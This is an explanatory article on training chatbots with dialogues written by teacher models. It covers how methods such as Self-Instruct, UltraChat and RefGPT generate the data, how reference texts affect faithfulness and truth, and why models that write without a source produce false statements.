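# Training language models on dialogues written by other models: false statements, reference texts and data quality

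## What it means to train a model on another model's dialogues

A large language model is a program that continues text. To turn one into a chatbot, developers train it further on example conversations. Since about 2023, those conversations have often come from a stronger language model instead of from people. The stronger model is called the teacher, and the model that trains on its dialogues is called the student. This method is cheap and can supply as much text as a developer will pay for. But the teacher sometimes writes false statements, and the student then trains on them as examples of how to answer. One remedy is to give the teacher a document, such as an encyclopedia article, and have it write the dialogue from that.

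### From continuing text to answering questions

Training begins with pretraining. The developer runs a very large body of text, much of it from the web, through a neural network and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Each adjustment should make the network give slightly more probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The resulting base model can recall many facts but has no settled habit of answering questions. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since a list of questions is a plausible continuation.

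Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, supplies the missing habit. The developer collects instruction data, meaning pairs or longer exchanges of user requests and assistant answers, and trains the base model to reproduce the answers token by token. The loss (the quantity that training pushes down) has the same form as in pretraining, except that a mask switches part of the text off. Lightly simplified from *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of open instruction datasets, it is:

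L = −Σⱼ mⱼ · log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

Here tⱼ is the j-th token of the conversation, and p is the probability the student assigns to it given the tokens before it. The mask mⱼ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's answers and 0 for all other tokens.

In this short training dialogue about an invented lighthouse, only the words in bold count toward the loss. The user asks, "When did the Kelder Point lighthouse open?" and the assistant answers, "**It opened in 1874.**" The user then asks, "Does it still work?" and the assistant answers, "**No, an automatic beacon replaced it in 1988.**" In the real data, special markers separate the messages, and the student receives the whole exchange as one sequence. The student predicts each answer from the text before it, including the user's questions, but is not trained to write the questions.

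Suppose, for simplicity, that the year is one token. If the student gives "1874" a probability of 0.02, that token adds −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it would add only about 0.1, so training adjusts the weights to raise the probability. The loss does not depend on when the lighthouse really opened, so if the teacher had written 1847, the same procedure would have raised the probability of 1847 instead.

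Training on dialogues also discards the teacher's uncertainty. *Distillation* is the general word for training a student model on a teacher model, but in its original, technical sense the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token. Here the student learns only from the finished text. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a study of the energy used in distillation, describes the teacher's outputs as "hard labels". If the teacher gave 1874 and 1847 almost equal probabilities, the dialogue still contains only the year it wrote, and the student is trained to predict that year.

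Developers differ in which turns they mask. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the general-purpose version of the Mellum 2 model trained on every assistant turn. The version that writes out its reasoning trained only on the final turn of each example, but its developers cut long conversations into as many as five examples so that earlier answers also served as targets. Some researchers have questioned whether to mask the user's side at all. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes training on the instructions too, and *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes weighting prompt and answer tokens separately. The usual mask is the special case in which prompt tokens have weight 0 and answer tokens have weight 1. Under these alternatives, the student learns to write the false premises in users' questions, which would only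 be context under the usual mask.

### Why models replaced human writers

People wrote the first widely influential data of this kind. To train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors and assembled about 13,000 training prompts with human-written answers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Writing such data by hand is slow. *Self-Instruct* (2022) argues for generating tasks and solutions by machine, because thinking up new tasks takes creativity and solving them takes expertise. Its method starts from 175 tasks and uses GPT-3 to expand them into 52,000 instructions.

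In 2023 several projects fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's openly released model, on text from OpenAI's models. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists the best known. Alpaca used 52,000 examples from text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model. Vicuna used 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. LLaMA-GPT-4 used GPT-4 to write new answers to Alpaca's instructions. According to the university slides *COSI 230B 2025 Lecture 20 Synthetic Annotation* (2025), Alpaca's whole dataset cost under $500, or less than a cent per example, and no human verified the outputs.

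Besides costing less, a model can produce a whole conversation of many turns from one prompt, whereas a person has to write both sides and keep them consistent. Datasets then grew. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training (everything that comes after pretraining), Nathan Lambert puts Alpaca at roughly 10 million tokens and Tülu 3, an open dataset from 2024, at roughly 500 million.

It is harder to date when model-written data became good enough to train on. Lambert argues that it only worked once teachers reached the level of GPT-4, because GPT-3.5-Turbo and its contemporaries were too unreliable to write or supervise it. Alpaca seems to count against this, since its teacher was weaker and the student still impressed people at the time, though that doesn't show the student was accurate. There is less dispute about current practice. Lambert judges that model-written text has "largely won"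 over human writing for instruction data, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes how NVIDIA refreshed its chat data with responses from recent Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models.

However, SFT no longer fully determines how a model behaves. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert describes it as the start of a long process in which reinforcement learning, which trains on scored attempts instead of fixed answers, accounts for a growing share of the final performance. Later training may therefore remove an error that came from the dialogues, and some of the finished model's errors will have come from elsewhere.

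### Three questions about one statement

Discussions of "hallucination" in generated data tend to mix up three things that a researcher has to check separately. We can suppose that the earlier statement is true and the Kelder Point lighthouse did open in 1874.

Whether a statement is true depends only on the world. A fluent but false statement, such as one that wrongly gives an opening date as 1847, is a factual hallucination.

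A reference text is a document that the developer gives the teacher model as the source for a dialogue. A statement is unfaithful if the reference text does not support it, even if the statement is true. For example, if the document describes a lighthouse without giving a date and the teacher adds the correct one, 1874, from memory, that statement is unfaithful. A faithful statement can also be false. If the document misprints the date as 1847 and the teacher copies it, the teacher has followed the document but added a false statement to the training data.

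Published hallucination rates often measure whether a model's statements are supported by its input, not whether they are true. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, looked at tasks such as summarisation, where the output should contain only information from the input. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. Those rates don't measure how much of the added information was correct.

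A fact is known to a student model if the student can recall it reliably before fine-tuning begins, and unknown otherwise, so the same fact can be known to one student and unknown to another. An obscure lighthouse may appear only once in a student's pretraining text, or never, in which case its date, 1874, is unknown to that student even if it is true and well supported. If the developer removes the reference text before training, the student is trained to state a date it can't recall. Fine-tuning experiments have tested the worry that this teaches the student to state dates in general, whether or not it can recall them.

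The differences between truth, support and the student's knowledge are clearest when a developer uses reference texts to prevent false statements. *RefGPT* (2023), a method for generating dialogues from documents, uses high-quality references "to ensure the truthfulness of the generated dialogues". A reference can directly ensure only that the document supports what the dialogue says. That support guarantees truth only where the document is right, so the choice of document matters a great deal. A reference text also does nothing to increase the student's knowledge before training. It may well make matters harder, because documents are full of details that a teacher writing from memory would have left out and that a smaller student has never learned.

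### Counting claims

A whole answer is usually too large to call true or false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 separate pieces of information in each sentence ChatGPT wrote, and 40% of the sentences mixed pieces that were supported by the source with pieces that were not. The paper therefore split answers into what it called atomic facts, though *atomic claims* is a better name because many turn out to be wrong. An atomic claim is the smallest statement in an answer that a checker can judge by itself. For example, "The lighthouse opened in 1874 and had two keepers" contains two atomic claims.

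FActScore is the share of an answer's atomic claims that a trusted source supports, averaged over answers. If the source supports seven of the ten claims in one answer and four of the five in another, the answers score 70% and 80%, and the model's FActScore is 75%. Pooling all fifteen claims would instead give 11/15, or about 73%, because the longer answer would then count for more. The average excludes prompts that the model declines to answer.

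The score measures precision but not coverage, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. Cutting the ten-claim answer to its three safest claims raises its score to 100%, but the reader learns less than half as much correct information. A student model can therefore improve its score by giving shorter answers or refusing hard questions. The score also weights every claim equally, so a wrong dose in a medical answer lowers it no more than a wrong founding date for the drug's manufacturer.

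What the calculation measures also depends on the source used to check the claims. Min and colleagues asked models for biographies and checked them against Wikipedia, because biographies contain few matters of opinion and Wikipedia covers people fairly well. They therefore measured whether Wikipedia supported each claim, which is a good but imperfect stand-in for whether the claim is true. When they re-examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, a tenth were annotation errors, typically because the information was missing from the person's own page. If the teacher's reference text replaces Wikipedia as the source, the same calculation measures faithfulness to that text. It can't measure what the student already knew, whatever the source, so a researcher has to test that by quizzing the student before fine-tuning.

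Checking by hand cost Min and colleagues $4 per answer. At that price, checking Alpaca's 52,000 answers would have cost about $208,000, compared with $500 or less to generate them, which partly explains why nobody checked them. Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a language model checks each claim against passages retrieved from the source. Its scores were within 2 percentage points of the human ones.

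### Where the errors can be measured

Theory gives reasons to expect a model that writes from memory to make mistakes, and to make them on some facts more than others. To measure the errors in a particular dataset, an auditor checks the teacher's dialogues and works out how many claims are false or unsupported.

A student's error rate can differ from the error rate in its training data. The student may not learn a false date that it saw once, and it may state false dates that no dialogue contained. Fine-tuning experiments test how the data affects the student by training students on datasets that differ in one respect, such as the share of false answers or of unknown facts, and then scoring what the students write. The results are harder to interpret because these students also learned from web text in pretraining. Training from scratch on generated text, as in *It's All Training* (2026),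 removes web pretraining, so the student's errors are better evidence about the generated text and its source documents.

In recursive experiments, researchers train one model on another's output, train the next on that model's output, and so on, tracking how accuracy and variety change with each generation. Both can decline, with rare content disappearing first, an effect called *model collapse*.

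## How the dialogues are generated, with and without a reference text

Most of the methods that developers used to generate dialogues from 2022 to 2024 gave the teacher only a request or a topic, and one gave it nothing. The teacher then had to recall the facts from whatever its weights retained of its training text. Grounded generation adds a document to the prompt, so the teacher can copy or paraphrase facts from it.

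### Growing a set of requests

*Self-Instruct* starts with 175 tasks that its researchers and their labmates wrote by hand, each with a request and one example of it. The program repeatedly draws eight requests from the pool, six written by people and two written by the model in earlier rounds, and GPT-3 uses them as examples to write new requests. In separate calls, GPT-3 labels each new request as a classification task or not, then writes an example with an output and, if the task needs one, an input. It normally writes the input first, but for classification tasks it writes the output first, because it otherwise favoured one label. For example, when asked for sentences to check for grammatical errors, it usually wrote correct ones.

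The program then discards any request whose wording overlaps heavily with an existing one, and any that mentions images or graphs, which a text model usually can't process. It also removes examples that pair the same input with different outputs. The remaining tasks join the pool, and the cycle repeats. The final set has 82,439 examples, whose answers average 19 words.

How much GPT-3 had to recall depended on the request. A request to put a sentence into the past tense includes everything required to answer it, but the date a lighthouse opened has to come from memory. About 44% of the examples had no input beyond the request, though many of those were probably creative tasks with no facts to get wrong. None of the filters checks whether an answer is true. One of the researchers reviewed 200 examples and accepted 58% of the outputs as correct.

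*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) kept the starting tasks, simplified the steps and used a stronger teacher model. The stronger teacher probably got more facts right, but the prompt still didn't supply any.

Alpaca's requests were mostly easy, and *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct to make them harder. ChatGPT rewrites the requests in four rounds. In each round, a program picks one of six rewriting prompts at random for each request. Five make the request more demanding by adding a constraint, deepening the question, making it more concrete, requiring more steps of reasoning, or attaching complicated input such as structured data. With the sixth, ChatGPT writes a new request in the same domain that is meant to be "even more rare". ChatGPT then answers the resulting request, with nothing else in the prompt.

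Suppose the original request is "When did the Kelder Point lighthouse open?" A harder version might be to compare its lamp with those of two other lighthouses from the same decade. The rewrite adds no facts to the prompt, so ChatGPT has to recall details of three lamps instead of one date. The sixth prompt adds to the difficulty because rarer subjects appear less often in the teacher's training text.

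Evol-Instruct also has a filter that removes failed rewrites. One rule discards a request and its answer if the answer contains the word "sorry" and is shorter than 80 words, on the assumption that the request was too hard for ChatGPT. This is a sensible way to catch broken requests, but it may also remove many of the teacher's "I don't know" answers, so the student is trained on fewer of them. The whole process took about 624,000 calls to ChatGPT and produced 250,000 requests.

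*Magpie* (2024) uses no starting tasks. A chat model has learned from sequences in which a special marker opens every user message, so if a developer sends it only the text up to and including that marker, it writes a user's request. The developer then sends the request back in the usual way and records the answer. The teacher model has to supply the topic, the question and the facts, including any premise in the question.

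With no examples in the prompt, the developer also has little control over the mix of requests. Few of Magpie's requests called for reasoning, and *Magpie* attributes weaker results on reasoning tasks to this. Its developers added a separate set of examples to compensate.

A more recent proposal tries to keep recalled knowledge out of the answers. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, argue that a teacher's answer mixes knowledge from pretraining with the skill of following instructions, and that only the skill transfers well to a student. Their method compares the teacher with the base model from which its developer made it. For each candidate next token v, given the request and the answer so far, it computes a score:

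s(v) = log p_chat(v) − log p_base(v)

The method picks the highest-scoring token among those whose probability under the chat model is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's. The score is high for a token that chat training made more likely, and close to zero for a token that is equally likely under both models.

The score doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. Suppose both models give the right year, 1874, a probability of 0.4, while the base model gives 1847 a probability of 0.1 and the chat model gives it 0.2. The scores are 0 for 1874 and ln 2, or about 0.69, for 1847, so the method writes the wrong year even though both models gave the right one a higher probability. These numbers are invented, and it's unclear how often this happens. Ichinose and colleagues had a model rate the answers and found their overall quality similar to that of ordinary answers, but such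 a rating could easily miss a wrong date.

### Simulating and recording conversations

Alpaca's examples are single exchanges, but chatbot users ask follow-up questions. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Baize*, had ChatGPT write both sides of a conversation in one call. Their prompt describes a human and an AI assistant taking turns to chat about a topic, which is a question from Quora or Stack Overflow. According to the prompt, the human will ask related questions until there are none left, and the assistant "tries not to ask questions". ChatGPT continues the transcript from an opening exchange of greetings.

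This produced 111,500 dialogues for about $100, or roughly a tenth of a cent each. One is about a Google Play account that has stopped working. The assistant suggests clearing the app's cache, and the user asks how to do it and whether it will delete anything. ChatGPT supplied all the steps and menu names in the answers from memory, because the Quora question contained none of them. It also wrote the follow-up questions, so an early mistake could become the premise of a later question.

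Answers written this way were much shorter than ChatGPT's usual ones. For a later version, Xu and colleagues kept the user's messages and had ChatGPT rewrite each answer in a separate call. This made the answers to the Quora questions about four times as long, and ChatGPT again had to write the extra text from memory.

*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead used two instances of ChatGPT, one to play the user and the other the assistant. Each instance reads the conversation so far and writes the next message. The simulated user tended to start behaving like an assistant, so Ding and colleagues explicitly told it to adopt various personalities. They also removed excessively polite messages, such as thanks, to make the user more realistic. The resulting dataset, UltraChat, contains about 1.5 million dialogues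 with an average length of 1,467 tokens, compared with 294 for Baize.

UltraChat dialogues start with one of three kinds of opening message, and the kind largely determines where the facts come from. For questions about the world, ChatGPT listed 30 broad topics and 30 to 50 subtopics for each, then wrote questions about every subtopic. Ding and colleagues also generated questions about the 10,000 things that Wikipedia articles mention most often. These questions give the teacher model a name or a topic, and it has to recall the facts. Requests for creative writing need fewer facts, although a user can ask for an essay on a real event.

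In the rest of UltraChat, the opening message contains a passage from C4, a large collection of web text, and a request to summarise, translate or rewrite it, or to answer questions about it. The teacher can read the facts it needs in the passage, but the passage may be wrong, and the simulated user may later ask about something it doesn't cover. The number of passages is also unclear, because Ding and colleagues report 10,000 passages with five requests for each, which would make 50,000 openings, but give the total as 500,000.

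LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) used real users' ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, so it didn't need simulated users. LMSYS converted the web pages back to formatted plain text, removed some inappropriate or low-quality samples, and split conversations that were too long for the student. Some users paste in a document and ask about it, while others ask out of curiosity without providing a text, leaving ChatGPT to recall the answer. Nobody labelled which conversations included a reference text.

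Xu and colleagues point out that people tend to share conversations when the answers satisfied them, and they count this as an advantage of the source. This does favour useful answers, but it is weaker evidence of quality for factual questions, because a user who had to ask when a lighthouse opened is unlikely to notice a wrong answer.

Developers have since combined real requests with newer teachers. Ichinose and colleagues describe two datasets that use requests from a million logged chatbot conversations without the original answers. Llama 3.1 405B wrote new answers for one dataset, and Gemma 2 27B wrote them for the other. These requests are realistic, but the teacher still has to recall any facts that the user didn't provide.

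### Writing from a reference text

*RefGPT* blames the errors in generated dialogues on how little information the prompts contain. A seed question or topic doesn't hold enough facts for a whole conversation, so the teacher makes up the difference from memory. The remedy is to supply the facts in the prompt, in five steps:

1. Choose the reference text. For general knowledge, RefGPT's developers used articles from English Wikipedia and from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia.
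2. Choose the number of turns by weighted random selection, and draw a word count for each message from a normal distribution. For an answer, the mean might be 300 words and the standard deviation 50.
3. Discard the reference if it is shorter than 80% of the length that the dialogue requires. Three answers of 300 words would need a reference of at least 720 words, counting only the answers.
4. Fill in a template that has a marker at each end and a numbered slot for every user and assistant message. Each slot holds the word count and an instruction about style or content, drawn at random from a prepared pool. For example, the user may have to ask a question in a young person's tone, or from the perspective of real life.
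5. Send the reference, a basic prompt and the template to the teacher in a single call. The basic prompt sets the language. It also tells the assistant to answer reasonable requests in detail and to refuse harmful ones with an explanation.

The template uses numbered slots because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often miscounted when the prompt simply asked for a number of turns, but were good at filling numbered slots. RefGPT tested this with GPT-3.5-turbo, generating 1,000 dialogues for each setting. The model followed the template in 97.4% of dialogues with three turns and 100-word answers, and in 86.5% of those with five turns and 600-word answers. These figures seem to cover only the dialogues that ended with the closing marker, since the paper also gives a lower set, with 70.4% for the five-turn, 600-word setting. The rates measure only format, so a dialogue that follows the template can still contain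 false statements in every slot.

RefGPT specifies word counts to avoid the short answers that Xu and colleagues noticed, and it gets long answers from one call. UltraChat gets them by calling the model separately for each message, which takes 2n calls for n turns and resends the growing conversation each time. Without a document, the teacher would have to recall more facts to write a longer answer, and so would have more chances to make errors.

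That is the reason for the 80% rule. When the reference is about as long as the dialogue, the teacher shouldn't run out of material. Length is a crude test, because a long article may still not contain what the simulated user asks about. The rule may also matter less than it seems. When RefGPT's developers cut the references to half and then a quarter of the required length, GPT-3.5-turbo mostly wrote shorter answers instead of adding facts.

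RefGPT's developers used GPT-4 as the teacher to generate two datasets. RefGPT-Fact contains 100,000 dialogues, half in English based on Wikipedia and half in Chinese based on Baidu Baike. RefGPT-Code contains 76,000 dialogues about programming, with public code from GitHub as the reference. In RefGPT's own checks, its dialogues contradicted the reference far less often than dialogues generated with the Baize or Self-Instruct methods. The developers warn that both datasets can inherit problems from their sources, including factual errors in the encyclopedias and bugs or malicious code on GitHub.

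Many encyclopedia articles cover subjects that hardly anyone asks about. RefGPT filtered these out by asking GPT-3.5-turbo whether it recognised each article's title and dropping the article if the answer was no. This probably also makes the facts in RefGPT-Fact a little more familiar to student models. But a model can recognise a title without having learned the details in the article, and a small student has learned less than GPT-3.5-turbo. The paper recommends filtering by page views instead.

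### From a passage to a finished dialogue

An invented passage of 95 words is enough to follow the procedure from start to finish:

> Kelder Point lighthouse stands on a granite headland at the mouth of the Sarn estuary. The harbour board opened it in 1874, after eleven ships struck the reef below in a single winter. The tower is 31 metres high. Its lamp first burned rapeseed oil and later paraffin. Two keepers and their families lived in the cottages beside it. In 1988 an automatic beacon replaced the keepers' lamp, and the last keeper, Ada Morrow, retired to the village of Stell. The cottages now house a small museum, open from April to September.

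Suppose the program chooses two turns. It draws a length of 15 words for each question, 45 for the first answer and 35 for the second, a total of 110 words. The reference passage must have at least 80% of that, or 88 words, and it does. If the program had drawn 100 words for each answer, it would have discarded the passage. It also draws from the pools of styles and contents, which gives a plain question for the first user slot and a question "from the perspective of real life" for the second.

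The teacher receives the passage, the basic prompt and the template, and returns the whole dialogue. The user begins, "I saw an old lighthouse at Kelder Point. When did it open, and why there?" The assistant replies, "The harbour board opened it in 1874, after eleven ships had struck the reef below the headland in a single winter. The tower is 31 metres high, and its lamp burned rapeseed oil at first and paraffin later. Two keepers lived beside it with their families."

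The user then asks, "Thanks. Could I take my children to see inside it if we visit in July?" The assistant answers, "Yes. The keepers' cottages are now a small museum, open from April to September. The lighthouse itself has run automatically since 1988. Children usually enjoy climbing the tower for the wide view over the estuary."

The passage supports everything in the first answer. It doesn't support the last sentence of the second, because it has no information about whether visitors can climb the tower. That sentence is unfaithful, though it may be true. The template made the mistake more likely by requiring a practical question, which the passage could only partly answer, and 35 words, which the supported facts didn't fill.

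RefGPT's real prompt allows additions like this. It tells the teacher to expand on the reference "and its relevant topic" and to offer further explanations or examples, but it doesn't forbid outside knowledge. In one of the printed dialogues, the user asks how Joomla, a program for building websites, compares with WordPress and similar products. The assistant answers that WordPress is easier to use and has a larger community. The part of the Wikipedia article that the paper prints mentions WordPress only in a ranking by popularity. The comparison is reasonable, and GPT-4 may well have recalled it from its training.

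### Whether the student sees the passage

The teacher needed the passage to write the lighthouse dialogue, but the developer can choose whether to leave it in the training example. A closed-book example leaves it out, so the student has to predict the answer from the question alone. An open-book example includes it in the prompt, usually within the user's first message, so the student can read the answer there. With the usual mask, the passage doesn't count toward the loss in either case. The only difference is in what precedes the answer. For the year, the two losses are:

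closed-book: −log p(1874 | question)

open-book: −log p(1874 | passage, question)

If the student has never come across this lighthouse, the first loss is much larger, because there is no passage to copy the year from. Closed-book training therefore pushes the student to store the date in its weights, or at least to state a date when a question asks for one. Open-book training gives it practice in finding the date in a text. The teacher's words are identical in both cases, so an audit of the dialogues for truth and faithfulness to the passage wouldn't detect any difference.

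RefGPT-Fact is closed-book, so its prompt bans phrases such as "according to the above information", which would teach the student to refer to a text that isn't there. The ban makes the dialogue read naturally, but it also removes the only sign that the assistant was reading from a text. The assistant therefore appears to recall details such as how many ships struck a reef.

In RefGPT-Code, whether the student sees the reference code depends on the task. For discussions of existing code, the developers insert the reference code into the user's first message after the dialogue is complete, which makes the example open-book. For requests to create code, the user describes a need without knowing that the reference exists, and the assistant has to produce code that follows it. The student sees that code only as the answer, so these examples are closed-book. Debugging examples fall between the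 two because the student sees a faulty version of the reference code but not the original. The teacher adds bugs to the reference code, the user posts the faulty version, and the assistant corrects it using the original.

These choices affect the length of the users' messages. *RefGPT* gives the following averages, in tokens, for the English part of each dataset:

| Dataset | User message | Assistant answer |
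|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 17.2 | 55.3 |
| Baize (Quora questions) | 15.7 | 43.2 |
| UltraChat (questions about the world) | 28.6 | 207.9 |
| ShareGPT | 75.6 | 268.8 |
| RefGPT-Fact | 28.1 | 269.5 |
| RefGPT-Code, discussion | 281.7 | 374.6 |
| RefGPT-Code, creation | 36.9 | 395.0 |
| RefGPT-Code, debugging | 155.7 | 380.8 |

RefGPT-Fact's dialogues are much like UltraChat's questions about the world, with short questions followed by long, detailed answers. The teacher model had a reference text when it generated RefGPT-Fact's answers but not UltraChat's, and the student model has to produce both kinds of answer without one. Real users wrote longer messages on average than simulated users, which may be partly because some pasted in material, but the average doesn't show how many did.

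### Using the document's own words as answers

RefGPT lets the teacher rephrase the document. *Dialog Inpainting* (Dai, Chaganty et al., 2022) describes an older technique that keeps the original wording. It treats the document as one half of a conversation, in which the writer says each sentence to an imaginary reader, and a model fills in the reader's questions.

The model first learns to restore missing messages in ordinary dialogues. According to *Causal Document-Grounded Dialogue Pre-training* (2023), which uses the same technique, training hides one message u_t of a complete dialogue at random and minimises

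−log p(u_t | u₁, …, u_{t−1}, ◇, u_{t+1}, …, u_T)

where ◇ marks the gap. To convert a document with sentences s₁ to s_m, a program arranges them as ◇, s₁, ◇, s₂, and so on. Nothing in that sequence shows that the reader should ask questions, so the program puts a greeting at the front, in which the writer claims to be an automated assistant that can answer questions about the document's title. The model fills the first gap, then reads its own question and fills the next, until none are left.

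Given the lighthouse passage, the model might write "When did it open?" before the sentence about the harbour board and "Does anyone still live there?" before the one about the museum. The assistant's answers are sentences from the document, so the model can't insert a false statement into them, but it can pair a sentence with the wrong question. If it writes "When did the lighthouse close?" before the sentence about 1988, the answer is still true, but the exchange implies that the lighthouse has closed.

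Encyclopedia sentences also make stiff answers, and some make poor ones. *Synthesizing Conversations from Unlabeled Documents using Automatic Response Segmentation* (2024) notes that the sentences in the original dataset weren't equally informative, and adds a step that divides the document into suitable responses before a model fills in the questions.

In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) apply the same reversal to requests of any kind. They fine-tune a model on a small set of examples, have it write a request that a given web document would answer, and then have it select the best pairs of request and document. People wrote the answers, so the model adds no errors of its own to them, but any errors already on the web page remain.

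### Retrieving documents and checking answers

A single document often can't answer a user's follow-up questions, as with the question about the children. In *Multi-Document Grounded Multi-Turn Synthetic Dialog Generation*, Lee, Gunasekara and colleagues (2024) search an index of about 11.4 million passages for new ones after every user message. Their teacher is the open model Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

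The teacher writes the first question from one document. A search program then retrieves the passages that best match the question, and the teacher answers from those. For each later turn i, the teacher writes a question qᵢ from the conversation so far, h, and the set of passages already retrieved, P. The search program looks for passages that match both qᵢ and h and adds any new ones to P. The teacher then writes the answer:

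aᵢ = Teacher(qᵢ, h, P)

If the user asks whether visitors can climb the lighthouse tower, the search might now find a page about the museum. It might also find one about another lighthouse, and the teacher has to tell them apart. The prompt for answers therefore instructs the teacher to look for evidence in the passages and check that its answer is consistent with its reasoning.

Lee and colleagues also control the type of question the user asks. An opening question may ask for a fact, a comparison or a synthesis of several passages, or it may be one the documents can't answer. Later questions follow up on an answer, ask for clarification or correct a misunderstanding. Given three examples of a type, the model wrote questions of that type only 5% of the time. The rate rose above 90% when a prompt for that type included an instruction to reason through the document first.

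Finally, Mixtral, which is also the teacher, judges each question and answer in light of the earlier conversation, and a program removes the answers the judge marks as incorrect. Because the same model does both jobs, the judge may well repeat the teacher's mistakes. When people checked 294 of the generated dialogues, they judged 73.1% of the answers correct. That figure is uncertain because agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 42% to 90%. The filtered training set also leaves out the unanswerable questions, so, as with Evol-Instruct's rule about the word "sorry", the student loses examples of how to respond when the information isn't there.

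The largest developers now build such steps into general tools. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software from NVIDIA that has helped generate about 10 trillion tokens, some for its Nemotron 3 models. The user defines a dataset as a table with one example per row and specifies how to fill each column. A column can hold source documents, randomly chosen attributes such as topic or difficulty, text from a model, or the results of a check. If the prompt for one column mentions another column, the software fills the other column first. The user inspects a small sample and revises the columns before generating the full dataset.

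In the lighthouse example, one column would hold the passage and another a randomly chosen type of user. A model would write a question from those two, and another column would hold the answer. A judge would then check whether the passage supports the answer. Because the passage stays in its own column, the developer could export the same dialogues with it (open-book) or without it (closed-book).

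Checks work best where a program can decide the result. NVIDIA generated 300,000 examples of database queries, used software to check each query against the rules of its database language, had five model judges score it, and kept only 96,500 examples. No such software exists for prose, so only a model or a person can tell whether the passage supports the claim about climbing the tower. Greco and colleagues advise checking with a different model from the one that wrote the answer, where possible. They also warn that strict filtering can remove difficult or rare cases, so a balanced dataset may become unbalanced.

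Errors can also enter before the teacher writes anything. Many source documents are scans that software has to convert into text. Greco and colleagues note that conversion mistakes carry over into questions and answers that still look well formed. If the software reads 1874 as 1814, the teacher will copy 1814 into the answer, and a judge that reads the same converted text will accept it.

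## Theory: why a model writing without a source states falsehoods

*RefGPT* attributes the false statements in generated dialogues to short prompts. A short prompt explains why the teacher model has to recall facts, but not why it recalls them wrongly, since a model with perfect memory could write a long dialogue from one line without a mistake. Statistical work on language models explains some of these errors.

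### More facts than the prompt contains

A rough estimate shows how much a teacher has to recall when the prompt contains only a question. Suppose the question is "When did the Kelder Point lighthouse open?" and the developer wants three 300-word answers. At 20 words per sentence, that is 45 sentences. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and at that rate the dialogue makes about 200 claims. The prompt supplies one fact, that there is a lighthouse at Kelder Point. Biographies are unusually dense, so a typical dialogue probably makes fewer claims, but nearly all of them would still come from memory.

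A teacher model could avoid stating falsehoods by writing less or by keeping to what it knows well. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote less when RefGPT's developers shortened its reference texts, so a lack of information doesn't by itself make a model invent facts. But many generation methods make both options harder by asking for long answers or rarer subjects.

### Facts that appear once in training

How well a model recalls a fact depends partly on how often the fact appeared in its training text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower limit on a pretrained model's errors under conditions that favour the model. They assumed that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, that the documents are independent random samples from an unchanging world, and that the model writes without a prompt. The limit applies to arbitrary facts, such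 as birthdays, which no rule can predict, but not to systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, whose rule a model can learn.

Kalai and Vempala also measure how far the model is from calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it writes with a given probability appear, on average, about that often in real text.

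Real text keeps mentioning facts that are missing from any finite sample. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next item will be new as the share of items in the sample that appear exactly once. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a training text concern people whose birthdays appear only once. About 20% of further birthday statements would then concern people whose birthdays are missing from the text, so a calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to statements that aren't in the text. The text doesn't show which of these are true, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

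Kalai and Vempala's simplest version of the limit holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. Even if the model remembers those facts perfectly, they matter because their number indicates how many other facts it never saw.

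### Writing a true statement and recognising one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their proof compares writing valid statements with recognising them. They imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of randomly chosen errors. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. A calibrated model that rarely wrote errors would give them little probability and do well on the test. It follows that if nothing in the training text separates valid statements from errors, a calibrated model must write errors:

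err ≥ 2 · err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here, err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_test is the model's error rate on the test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the share of the model's output that consists of statements above the threshold with the same share of the training text.

Suppose the training text doesn't contain the birthday of Ada Morrow, the last keeper at Kelder Point, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. With 364 wrong dates, the threshold is 1/364, so every date falls just below it and the model rejects them all. Rejecting the wrong dates is correct, but the true date makes up half the test, so err_test is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula therefore gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate would be 364/365,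 which also rounds to 99.7%.

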